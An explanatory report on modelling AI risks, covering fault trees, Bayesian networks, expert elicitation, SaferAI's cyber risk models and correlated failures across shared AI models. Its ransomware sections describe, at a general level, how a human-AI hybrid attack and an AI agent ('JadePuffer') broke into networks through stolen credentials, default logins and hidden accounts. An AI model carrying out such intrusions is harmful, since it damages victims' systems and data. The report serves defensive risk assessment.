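# Modelling the risks of advanced AI together, and finding problems early

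## What is AI risk modelling, and why do it together?

AI risk modelling means working out how a source of danger in artificial intelligence could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and to a 1975 US government study that estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in AI as still in its infancy. Most AI risk modelling so far concerns deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

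One example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals use software to scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them. Between 10 and 19 September 2026, criminals moved through the network of a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026). The security firm Bitdefender attributed the attack to an affiliate of the 3AM group. The core group writes the encrypting software and leases it to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and share the proceeds, as ITPro explains in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

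Bitdefender's researchers concluded that a person had chosen the goals and an AI model had done the mechanical work. They inferred this largely from timing. When a command failed, the next version followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether one detail had changed or the whole command had, and people usually take longer to rewrite a whole command than to change one word. Moving to a new task took minutes. This evidence is circumstantial, drawn from traces the attackers left on the network, but it is hard to explain without some automation.

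In the vocabulary of risk modelling, the hazard, meaning the source of possible harm, was an AI model's ability to write and repair intrusion commands, in the hands of a criminal. The scenario is the ordered chain of events from that hazard to the harm the schools suffered. The attackers got in by a route that Bitdefender could not establish, took passwords from the backup system, created two hidden administrator accounts and copied out financial files. They then linked the schools' separate account directories within about three hours, which gave them access across all of them, and encrypted the machines.

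Severity is the size of the harm, measured in a unit that the modeller has to choose. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of cyberattacks, including one for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and measured all harm in US dollars. They acknowledge that this leaves out psychological and physical harm.

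Likelihood is the chance that the chain runs to its end in a given period, and we can learn almost nothing about it from a single case. Surveys are of limited help. In 2026 the security vendor Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and CBS News, in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, reported that 84% of the ransomware victims among them said that attackers had used AI. This figure relies on the victims' own accounts and covers only organisations that were already hit. To estimate a likelihood, we would also need to know how many organisations escaped, and how many of the victims would have lost their files without AI. Ransomware does not need AI; researchers had seen 3AM's encryptor by February 2023. Risk modellers therefore try to isolate the uplift, the increase in risk due to AI. Murray and colleagues estimate four quantities with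 and without AI: the number of criminal groups, how often each one tries, how often an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Risk as three questions

Much of this work goes back to a definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Their starting point was practical: people cannot avoid risk, only choose between risks, and to choose they need a clear way of expressing it. To ask about a risk is to ask three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? How bad would it be? The answers form a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *l* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of such triplets:

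R = {⟨s₁, l₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, l₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, lₙ, xₙ⟩}

The triplets list probability and damage separately, but people often multiply the two into a single average, which hides how large the possible loss is. Suppose a group of schools faces two risks each year, an even chance of losing £20,000 and a one in ten thousand chance of losing £100 million. Both average out at £10,000 a year, but the schools could absorb a £20,000 loss from their budget, while losing £100 million would force them to close.

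Writing risk as a set of scenarios also raises the question of what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the set to be complete, or at least to include every important scenario. Engineers can partly achieve this for a reactor. But an AI system has general abilities and works in open-ended settings, so any list of scenarios will cover only part of what could go wrong. Participants in the expert workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues suspected that, for this reason, many current risk models give only a lower bound on the true risk.

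Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. Each is weak alone. Suppose the schools' IT manager has only the scenario. The manager knows that the attackers went through the backup system, and could isolate the backups, replace the ten workstations that still ran an unsupported version of Windows, or hire someone to watch the network at night. The scenario doesn't show which of these to spend the money on. Building it still has some value even without numbers, because writing out the steps exposes hidden assumptions and shows where an attacker could get stuck.

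Analysts who estimate probabilities without a scenario can get them wrong. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords. Attackers learn from their failures, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Without a causal account, the analyst also cannot work out which number should change when AI improves or when a defender adds a safeguard.

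Risks can be estimated without precise figures. The British government's National Risk Register places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact, each divided into bands. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends numbers where the evidence supports them and systematic scenarios where the margin of error would be unacceptably large, as it may be for loss of control. Bands are often enough for ranking threats, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost, which is the main reason for wanting numbers. However, people may give a figure too much weight because it looks exact.

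### Evaluations, safety cases and forecasts

Three other exercises overlap with risk modelling. Of these, AI developers rely most on capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do. Evaluators often score the system on a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark, such as the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. Murray and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, at about 20% on Cybench, and the company's Claude 4.5 at 60%. The hazard had clearly grown, but losses from hacking did not necessarily triple, because they also depend on who uses the AI model, against whom, and how well the victims have protected themselves.

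A second extortion case illustrates this. In 2026 the security firm Sysdig described an attack it named JadePuffer, in which an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little human direction) ran the intrusion. According to Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, the intrusion came through a known flaw that nobody had patched, and the agent then found a storage system that still had its factory-default login. An agent with the same abilities would have needed a harder route into a well-maintained network. Sysdig clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, as ITPro reported in *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, so press accounts that called the attack fully autonomous went too far. When Bug.hr covered Sysdig's findings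 in July 2026, in *AI prvi put samostalno izvela ransomware napad*, nobody had independently confirmed them.

Evaluations remain a necessary input, and much of their appeal is that they are relatively simple to run. But Caputo and colleagues caution that they give only a lower bound on what a system can do. Better tools and techniques can raise its performance after release. A developer that tightens its safeguards whenever a score crosses a threshold also cannot tell how much the safeguards reduced the risk, because it never estimated the risk.

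A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A developer might claim that its AI model cannot materially help a ransomware gang, divide the claim into smaller ones about particular gangs and targets, and cite test results for each. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case needs only enough evidence to make its claim credible, whereas someone building a risk model looks for all the important ways the harm could happen. People writing safety cases also replace claims they cannot test with related claims they can, which may be reasonable in an argument but distorts a model of how things fail. Touzet and colleagues repeat the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive safety case can hide failures that nobody examined. It makes sense to use risk models within safety cases, as part of the evidence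 that the developer has found and estimated the main hazards.

Forecasts also differ from risk models. Bitdefender's researchers, for example, expect attacks like the one on the schools to become more common in 2027. They may well be right, but a school cannot do much with this forecast because it does not explain how the attacks would succeed or what would change if the school kept its backups offline. Risk models are meant to answer such conditional questions, and they can be useful even when their totals are wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe two risk models whose estimates of yearly damage differ widely but which rank the same countermeasures in the same order. They say the purpose is to equip people to make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, which does not require perfect prediction. Risk models do use forecasts as inputs, such as how many criminal groups will be using AI next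 year.

### AI ecosystems and their components

An AI ecosystem is a set of AI models, agents, tools, data, chips, hosting services, firms and users that depend on one another. A component is any one of these parts. Broadly, chip makers sell processors to companies that run data centres, and those companies rent computing power to AI developers, who train AI models on data that they collect or buy. A developer then sells access to its model over the internet, or publishes it for others to run. Software firms build the model into products and connect it to tools such as a browser, a database or a program that executes code. Businesses and individuals use these products. Some large technology companies play several of these roles.

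JadePuffer carried out much of such a chain. The unpatched flaw was in Langflow, a tool that companies use to build AI applications. The agent searched that server for access keys to AI services and for cloud logins. What it found led it to a separate machine, where it broke into Nacos, a configuration tool from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weak points were in ordinary software, some of it around AI models and some of it elsewhere, so testing the victim's AI models for dangerous abilities would not have found them.

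Neither phrase has a fixed technical meaning. Caputo and colleagues write of a "risk ecosystem" that includes malicious groups and the protections against them, while Jackson and colleagues also use "ecosystem" for the community that builds evaluations and risk models. In one of Touzet and colleagues' engineering examples, a component is the mechanism inside a single AI system that is meant to keep its behaviour in line with its developers' intentions. "AI system" is the narrower term, which Jackson and colleagues use for an AI model plus its tools, interfaces and the software that drives it through a task. The wider view matters for risk because a chain of events can pass through the products of firms that have never dealt with one another.

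### Why model risk jointly

The evidence about AI risks is scattered across different organisations. A developer can test its own AI model and watch how customers use it, but it is badly placed to survey criminal groups. Caputo and colleagues think governments may be better suited to that job. Victims and the security firms that investigate hold the traces of real attacks. Public records fill few of the gaps, since the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Any one of these parties could build a risk model from the evidence it holds, but it would have to guess at the rest.

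Harm also crosses borders. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used a commercial AI coding agent against six organisations in several countries in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. Ghost, a ransomware group that Murray and colleagues list among the historical examples for their small-firm risk model, hit victims in more than 70 countries. An analyst in one country sees only a fraction of the incidents, perhaps too few to estimate how often they occur. A government that counts only its own country's losses will undervalue a safeguard that mostly benefits other countries.

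Developers assess their own systems, but society accepts the risk from all of them collectively, as Caputo and colleagues stress, and the overall level is hard to determine. Suppose that ten developers each hold the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own systems to 1%, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and no single developer has to justify that figure. Real risks are not independent, and nobody can work out the necessary corrections from inside one company. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed tool, their failures may happen together, making catastrophes rarer but larger. If a criminal whom one developer blocks moves to a competitor's AI model, the safeguard improves the first developer's own assessment but barely reduces the total risk.

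This case is based on where the information is held and where the harm would fall, not on a comparison of joint and separate modelling. It also does not require a single official risk model. Participants in a workshop convened by Jackson and colleagues leaned towards using several risk models with different assumptions, because agreement among them raises confidence and disagreement shows which assumption to examine. Caputo and colleagues credit the current variety of methods with encouraging experimentation, though it also makes results hard to compare. Joint work could therefore be fairly modest, with common terms, pooled evidence and regular comparison. Whether an international body could do it free of political pressure is a harder question.

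Even the modest version has three practical problems: building the risk models, sharing them, and acting on them in time. Developers know their systems best but have commercial reasons to present the risks as small. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. They also thought no organisation should audit a developer it has previously helped.

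A scenario detailed enough to help a defender may also help an attacker, so the workshop favoured sharing in tiers, with general findings open to a wide audience and detailed steps and figures reserved for trusted technical bodies. A company that reveals a danger before it has a remedy also risks legal claims and damage to its reputation, so participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose early.

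The recorded activity in the schools' network spanned nine days, and JadePuffer's agent went from a failed login to a working one in 31 seconds. An international assessment cannot work that fast, so it has to identify the danger while it is still a hazard. Its warning also has to reach someone with the power to act, with enough lead time (the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of) to change the outcome. A yearly report may come too late. Jackson and colleagues found general agreement that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision without waiting for a scheduled date.

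## How is a risk model of an AI threat built?

Modellers usually draw a scenario as a diagram before they assign numbers to it. The common diagrams are fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. Any of them could describe the ransomware attack on the British schools, but each helps answer different questions about it.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the schools, the event at the top might be the permanent loss of their files. That happens only if intruders enter the network, gain administrator rights and run the encrypting software, and the schools have no usable backup. All four conditions are necessary, so the modeller joins them with an AND gate and then breaks each one down further. Intruders might enter with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. Either is enough, so the modeller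 joins those two with an OR gate. The finished tree shows which combinations of failures would cause the harm, and where a single safeguard would prevent it. Here, a backup that the intruders cannot reach would prevent the permanent loss of files, however they got in.

The gates also determine how the modeller combines probabilities. At an AND gate, the modeller multiplies them. At an OR gate, the modeller works out the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one. If a stolen password works 30% of the time and a flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are unrelated, an intruder who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE gate for attackers who can try only one route. Its example is a thief who could send stolen data out through disguised internet traffic or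 have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but would risk exposure by doing both. An intruder who had to choose between the password and the flaw would get in at most 30% of the time.

An event tree works forwards from something that has already gone wrong. Suppose an intruder has just entered the schools' network. There is a 40% chance that somebody notices in time, and if nobody does, a 70% chance that the backups survive. (These figures are invented.) The tree has three endings. The schools stop the attack 40% of the time, lose some days of work but restore their files 42% of the time, and lose the files 18% of the time. A fault tree for lost files would leave out the ending where the schools restore their files, even though it is the most common and could account for much of the damage.

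The 1975 reactor study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to Jackson and colleagues. However, trees are poorly suited to causes that affect many branches at once. For example, a school with a badly maintained network is more likely to let an intruder in, less likely to notice, and less likely to have good backups.

A Bayesian network can represent this using variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that the value of the first variable changes the probabilities of the second. The modeller could draw arrows from "how well maintained is the school's computer network?" to entry, detection and backups. We can also reason backwards along the arrows. Say half of all schools are weak, and an intruder gets into 90% of the weak ones and 10% of the strong ones. If we learn that an intruder has got into a particular school, the chance that it is weak rises from 50% to 90%,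 and our estimates for every later step should rise too. The arrows must not form a loop, which keeps the calculation manageable. Trees and networks also combine well. Murray and colleagues, for example, embed small fault and event trees inside a larger Bayesian network.

### From a scenario to a baseline

The method Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, a research organisation, has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break them into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose risk indicators, use these to estimate uplift, and combine the estimates.

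Risk modellers choose scenarios by asking who attacks, whom they attack and how. In cybersecurity, the categories that Murray and colleagues used give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They kept those that are common in the historical record and where AI seemed likely to help, and dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. This favours familiar attacks, although experts told them that AI might lead to quite new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with self-spreading software. Murray and colleagues consider the omission acceptable because they look only twelve months ahead and new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk in that time, but it would be harder to defend over five years.

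The modellers then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Multiplying these four factors gives the expected damage per year. The modellers split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry, moving between machines and taking data out. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

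The modeller has to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match with a test of an AI model, and they show where a defender could interrupt the attack. But each division forces the modeller to name particular routes and leave out others. An expert who estimates the chance that a state's hackers get into a network can allow for routes that nobody has written down. If the modeller asks about each route separately, the total leaves out the unlisted ones. Experts may also imagine different versions of a narrow step, in which case their combined answers do not describe any attack that could really happen.

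The baseline is an estimate of every factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, for a total of 1,000. Each attempt has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.02, so 20 attempts succeed. At $1m of damage each, the expected damage is $20m a year.

Real baselines are much harder to estimate, because attackers do not publish their failures, victims often hide attacks, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. Murray and colleagues therefore had an expert review each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with invented reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors. An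 expert who sees a finished estimate may also stay closer to it than one who starts from nothing. Baselines will become even harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, because there will be few recent attacks without AI to compare against.

### Estimating what AI adds

Nobody has good data on how much AI raises each factor, so Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as risk indicators instead. Controlled experiments, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, would be more informative, but they are expensive, and their results apply only to the AI model tested.

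For their cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks. They rejected multiple-choice benchmarks, which are too unlike real attacks, and those that use another AI model to mark the answers, because the scores change whenever the marker does. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, which matters in several of the attacks they modelled. The researchers acknowledge this gap and assume that skill at hacking gives some indication of skill at deceiving people. This assumption is weak, since an AI model could be good at writing convincing emails but poor at hacking.

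Converting a score into an uplift relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an early pilot, examined one step of an attack on a large company, the step in which a criminal group that has already deceived an employee must create and install malicious software. Forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they asked what the group's chance of success would be with help from an AI model if that task was the hardest the model could reliably solve.

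The experts estimated 30–35% for the AI models of the time, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. They disagreed widely, and only seven of them answered every question. The researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what was asked.

The pilot and the later study both follow the IDEA protocol. In its full form, each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. Asking for the limits as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert privately gives a revised estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree.

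Suppose experts gave the following answers for the invented example. AI raises the number of attackers to 120 and the number of attempts to 15 each. The four steps now succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.045. Damage per successful attempt rises to $1.2m, because the attackers find more valuable files. Of 1,800 attempts, 81 succeed, and the total expected damage is $97.2m.

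| Factor (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.045 | 2.25 |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.2m | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20m | $97.2m | 4.86 |

No single estimate rises by more than half, but together they multiply the damage almost fivefold. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which lets us divide the rise between the factors. The higher chance of success accounts for about 51% of it, the extra attempts for 26%, and the extra attackers and extra damage for about 12% each. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues attribute uplift using Shapley values, a method of sharing credit between factors, which gives the same result when the factors multiply.

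For a defender, the ratios are more useful than the shares. Bringing the last step back from 0.3 to 0.2 would cut the expected damage to $64.8m, and so would bringing the attempts back from 15 to 10. Since both changes have the same effect in the risk model, the defender should choose whichever is cheaper.

### Combining the estimates

Monte Carlo simulation captures the experts' uncertainty, which the figure of $97.2m does not show. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, giving more likely values a higher chance, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that shows the average damage, the spread, and the chance that the damage exceeds any given amount.

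Suppose the experts think attackers with AI are as likely to make 10 attempts a year as 20, and that the cost per success is as likely to be $1m as $1.4m. The averages are still 15 attempts and $1.2m. The simulation would produce four results about equally often: $54m, $75.6m, $108m and $151.2m. Their average is still $97.2m, but the results also show an even chance that the damage exceeds $100m, which may matter more to an insurer.

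Real ranges are continuous, so Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which stays between zero and one. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the damage per attack is at least $0.2 million, most likely $1 million and at most $4 million, the average is about $1.37 million. Multiplying the most likely values would therefore understate the risk when ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it, as they often do for damage.

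In each run, the computer takes all its values from one expert. An expert who expects many attempts may also expect expensive ones, and mixing answers from different experts would hide this link. If the high values always went together in the example above, the only possible results would be $54m and $151.2m, and the average would rise to $102.6m.

The ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year, so they can leave out a rare and enormous loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such losses separately.

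### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the attack's overall chance of success only if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers have succeeded at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the time.

Now suppose half the targets are weak, so each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and half are strong, so each step succeeds with probability 0.1. The average success rate at each step is still 0.5. But the attack succeeds against 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the weak targets and almost none of the strong ones, so it succeeds about 33% of the time overall. Multiplying the averages gave a result that was too low by a factor of five, even though each average was correct.

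The reason is that the strong targets drop out early. After the first step, nine in ten of the remaining targets are weak, so the chance of success at the second step is 0.82. At the third it is 0.89 and at the fourth 0.90. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 gives the right answer. This is why Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. That chance is difficult to estimate because the expert has to consider only the targets that remain, and published statistics rarely describe them.

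Dependence can also lower the risk. An attacker who can use either of two routes, each with an average success rate of 0.5, gets in 75% of the time if the routes are independent. With the same weak and strong targets, the figure falls to 59%, because a target that blocks one route tends to block the other. A modeller who assumes independence will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that a chain of necessary steps succeeds, and overestimate how much alternative routes help the attacker.

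The cyber risk models account for dependence between steps but leave out other kinds. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model this connection. Adding such links soon takes much more work, because five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, which they call "rarely justified".

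### The nine cyber risk models

The cyber study of December 2025 is the fullest trial of the method so far. The paper lists Malcolm Murray first, but some papers, including the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, cite it under Steve Barrett's name. Its nine risk models range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers who steal missile designs. The other seven cover data theft using bought passwords, the theft and sale of logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of smaller and larger electricity companies.

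For the ransomware model of small firms, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each participant had to give 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They made the estimates alone, discussed the results in an online workshop, and then made them again. The process took weeks or months, and the researchers did not have the resources to repeat it eight times.

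Instead they simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to answer as each one. One human expert then checked all the values for plausibility.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for amateur invoice fraud, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. The estimated risk was higher still with a hypothetical AI model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. There was no sign that AI consistently helps skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Of the 14 tactics, AI helped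 most with getting into systems, running malicious code, and causing the final damage.

The ransomware models gave no clear sign that AI lets criminals move on to larger victims. The number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for electricity companies were mixed. Attackers increased more for the bigger companies than for the smaller ones, but successful attacks increased less.

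The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained this partly by saying that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The baseline ranges had long tails of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. We should probably not conclude that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

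Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for small-firm ransomware, which provides a useful check on the rest. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was far larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts were also less consistent. For some factors, they expected less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although they were told it could also solve the easier ones.

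The human answers also had problems. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An expert who disagrees with the group has reason to give a wider range, but while some of the nine did this, others hardly did. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. There is no record of real attacks to compare the answers with, so we don't know whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth.

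The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios is weaker than it sounds, because human experts estimated how much AI helps criminals in only one of them. The estimates for the rest come largely from one AI model. If the experts were right about ransomware attacks on small firms, the totals for the other scenarios may well be too low. The study also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards in the AI model and that defenders do not improve their protection in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up.

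Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, so they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Even these comparisons need some caution, because the simulated experts agreed with the humans on probabilities but gave much lower quantities. An attack that AI mainly makes more frequent could therefore rank below one that AI mainly makes more effective, even if the first is more dangerous.

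### Bands and thresholds

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity, spanning orders of magnitude, rather than exact figures. They argue that precise probabilities make sense where there are records of past failures, and that there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and cables. Nobody can break an AI model down into parts like these, and it may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

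Their framework puts more effort into finding hazards than SaferAI's does. Assessors review an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and record the assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook collects the results in a report card. The approach makes assessors less likely to consider only well-known dangers, but Murray and colleagues point out that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

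Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused. In the ransomware example, all four steps of the attack would fall under the third probability. The formula is quick to use, but on its own it does not show which step a defender should work on.

Bands can also hide important changes. In the invented example, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 20 to 81 a year and the damage per attack from $1m to $1.2m. If each band covers a factor of ten, neither figure changes band, so the report card does not show that expected damage has risen nearly fivefold. This is a serious problem for a familiar crime with some data, but it matters less for loss of control, where the margin of error may be wider than a band.

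In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start instead with the decision about when the risk from an AI system becomes unacceptable, so that a developer or regulator has to act. They reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by January 2026 and found most of them hard to apply. Google's referred to "sufficient uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", all without a number. Magic, a smaller developer, did give a number. One of its criteria was a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Most companies also defined their thresholds by what an AI model can do, but Meta defined its own by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network.

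Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that would turn such phrases into probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Suppose, to invent another example, that a regulator orders a review if the chance that a new AI model gives criminals serious help exceeds 30%. Before testing, the network puts this chance at 20%. The AI model then passes a hacking test, as do 80% of models that give such help and 30% of models that don't. The chance rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24), or 40%, and the review begins. Other evidence, such as a new defence that stops most of the attacks, could bring the risk back down. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

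SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, so the two proposals differ mainly in what their networks include. SaferAI models one kind of attack in detail and estimates the damage. Jackson and colleagues model the wider system, including defences, and assess whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Modelling the wider system can require many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which would have to come from experts. Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to represent an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

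A ransomware insurer would probably learn more from SaferAI's approach, and a regulator deciding when to intervene might prefer the threshold network. The choice of model also affects whether countries can pool their work. If two groups model the same attack with different structures, it is hard to tell whether their answers differ because of the evidence or the diagram. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

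## How can risks that arise between AI systems be modelled?

SaferAI's cyber risk models each follow one kind of attacker using one AI model. Adding up the estimated risk from each AI system could give the expected number of failures across a whole AI ecosystem, but not whether they would come one at a time or all at once. For example, if ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing this year, the expected number of failures is 0.1, whether or not the failures are connected. The sum is also too low if the 1% comes from testing each system alone, because such tests leave out the failures that one system causes in another, and anything that several systems can do together but none can do by itself.

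Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation, even though the systems would soon interact. An AI system can work as intended in its own setting and still contribute to serious harm across a network.

### Shared dependence on one component

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to schedule urgent treatment, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If all ten systems rely on the same AI model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, but patients are much worse off in the second, because the other hospitals can take in urgent patients when one system fails but not when all ten fail together.

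Most real cases lie in between. In the middle column below, each hospital has a 0.5% chance of failing independently of the others, and there is a 0.5% chance of a fault that hits all ten.

| Invented figures, per year | Independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |

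Even a small shared risk changes the result. If a hundredth of each hospital's risk came from a common fault, all ten would fail together about once in 10,000 years. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, and in established industries they can estimate it from records of past breakdowns. There are few such records for AI, so a modeller has to guess the beta factor, even though it affects the result more than any other number.

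Sharing an AI model also has advantages. It makes a year with no failures more likely, and one well-maintained model may fail less often than ten neglected ones. Whether ten hospitals should share a model depends on how much worse simultaneous failures would be than separate ones.

Buying from different suppliers may not make the failures independent either. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-resourced companies can train the most advanced AI models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones, although cheaper rivals had begun to appear by early 2025. Developers also train on overlapping data, and sometimes on text written by other AI models. This matters when one AI model checks another's work. Two checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions.

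Touzet and colleagues suggest representing such dependence with tools such as a copula, a formula that combines the separate chances of several events with an assumption about how strongly they are linked. Banks used copulas before 2008 to value bundles of mortgages, and many badly underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. The mathematics was sound, but the assumed strength of the link was based on data from years when house prices were rising.

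### Failures that cascade

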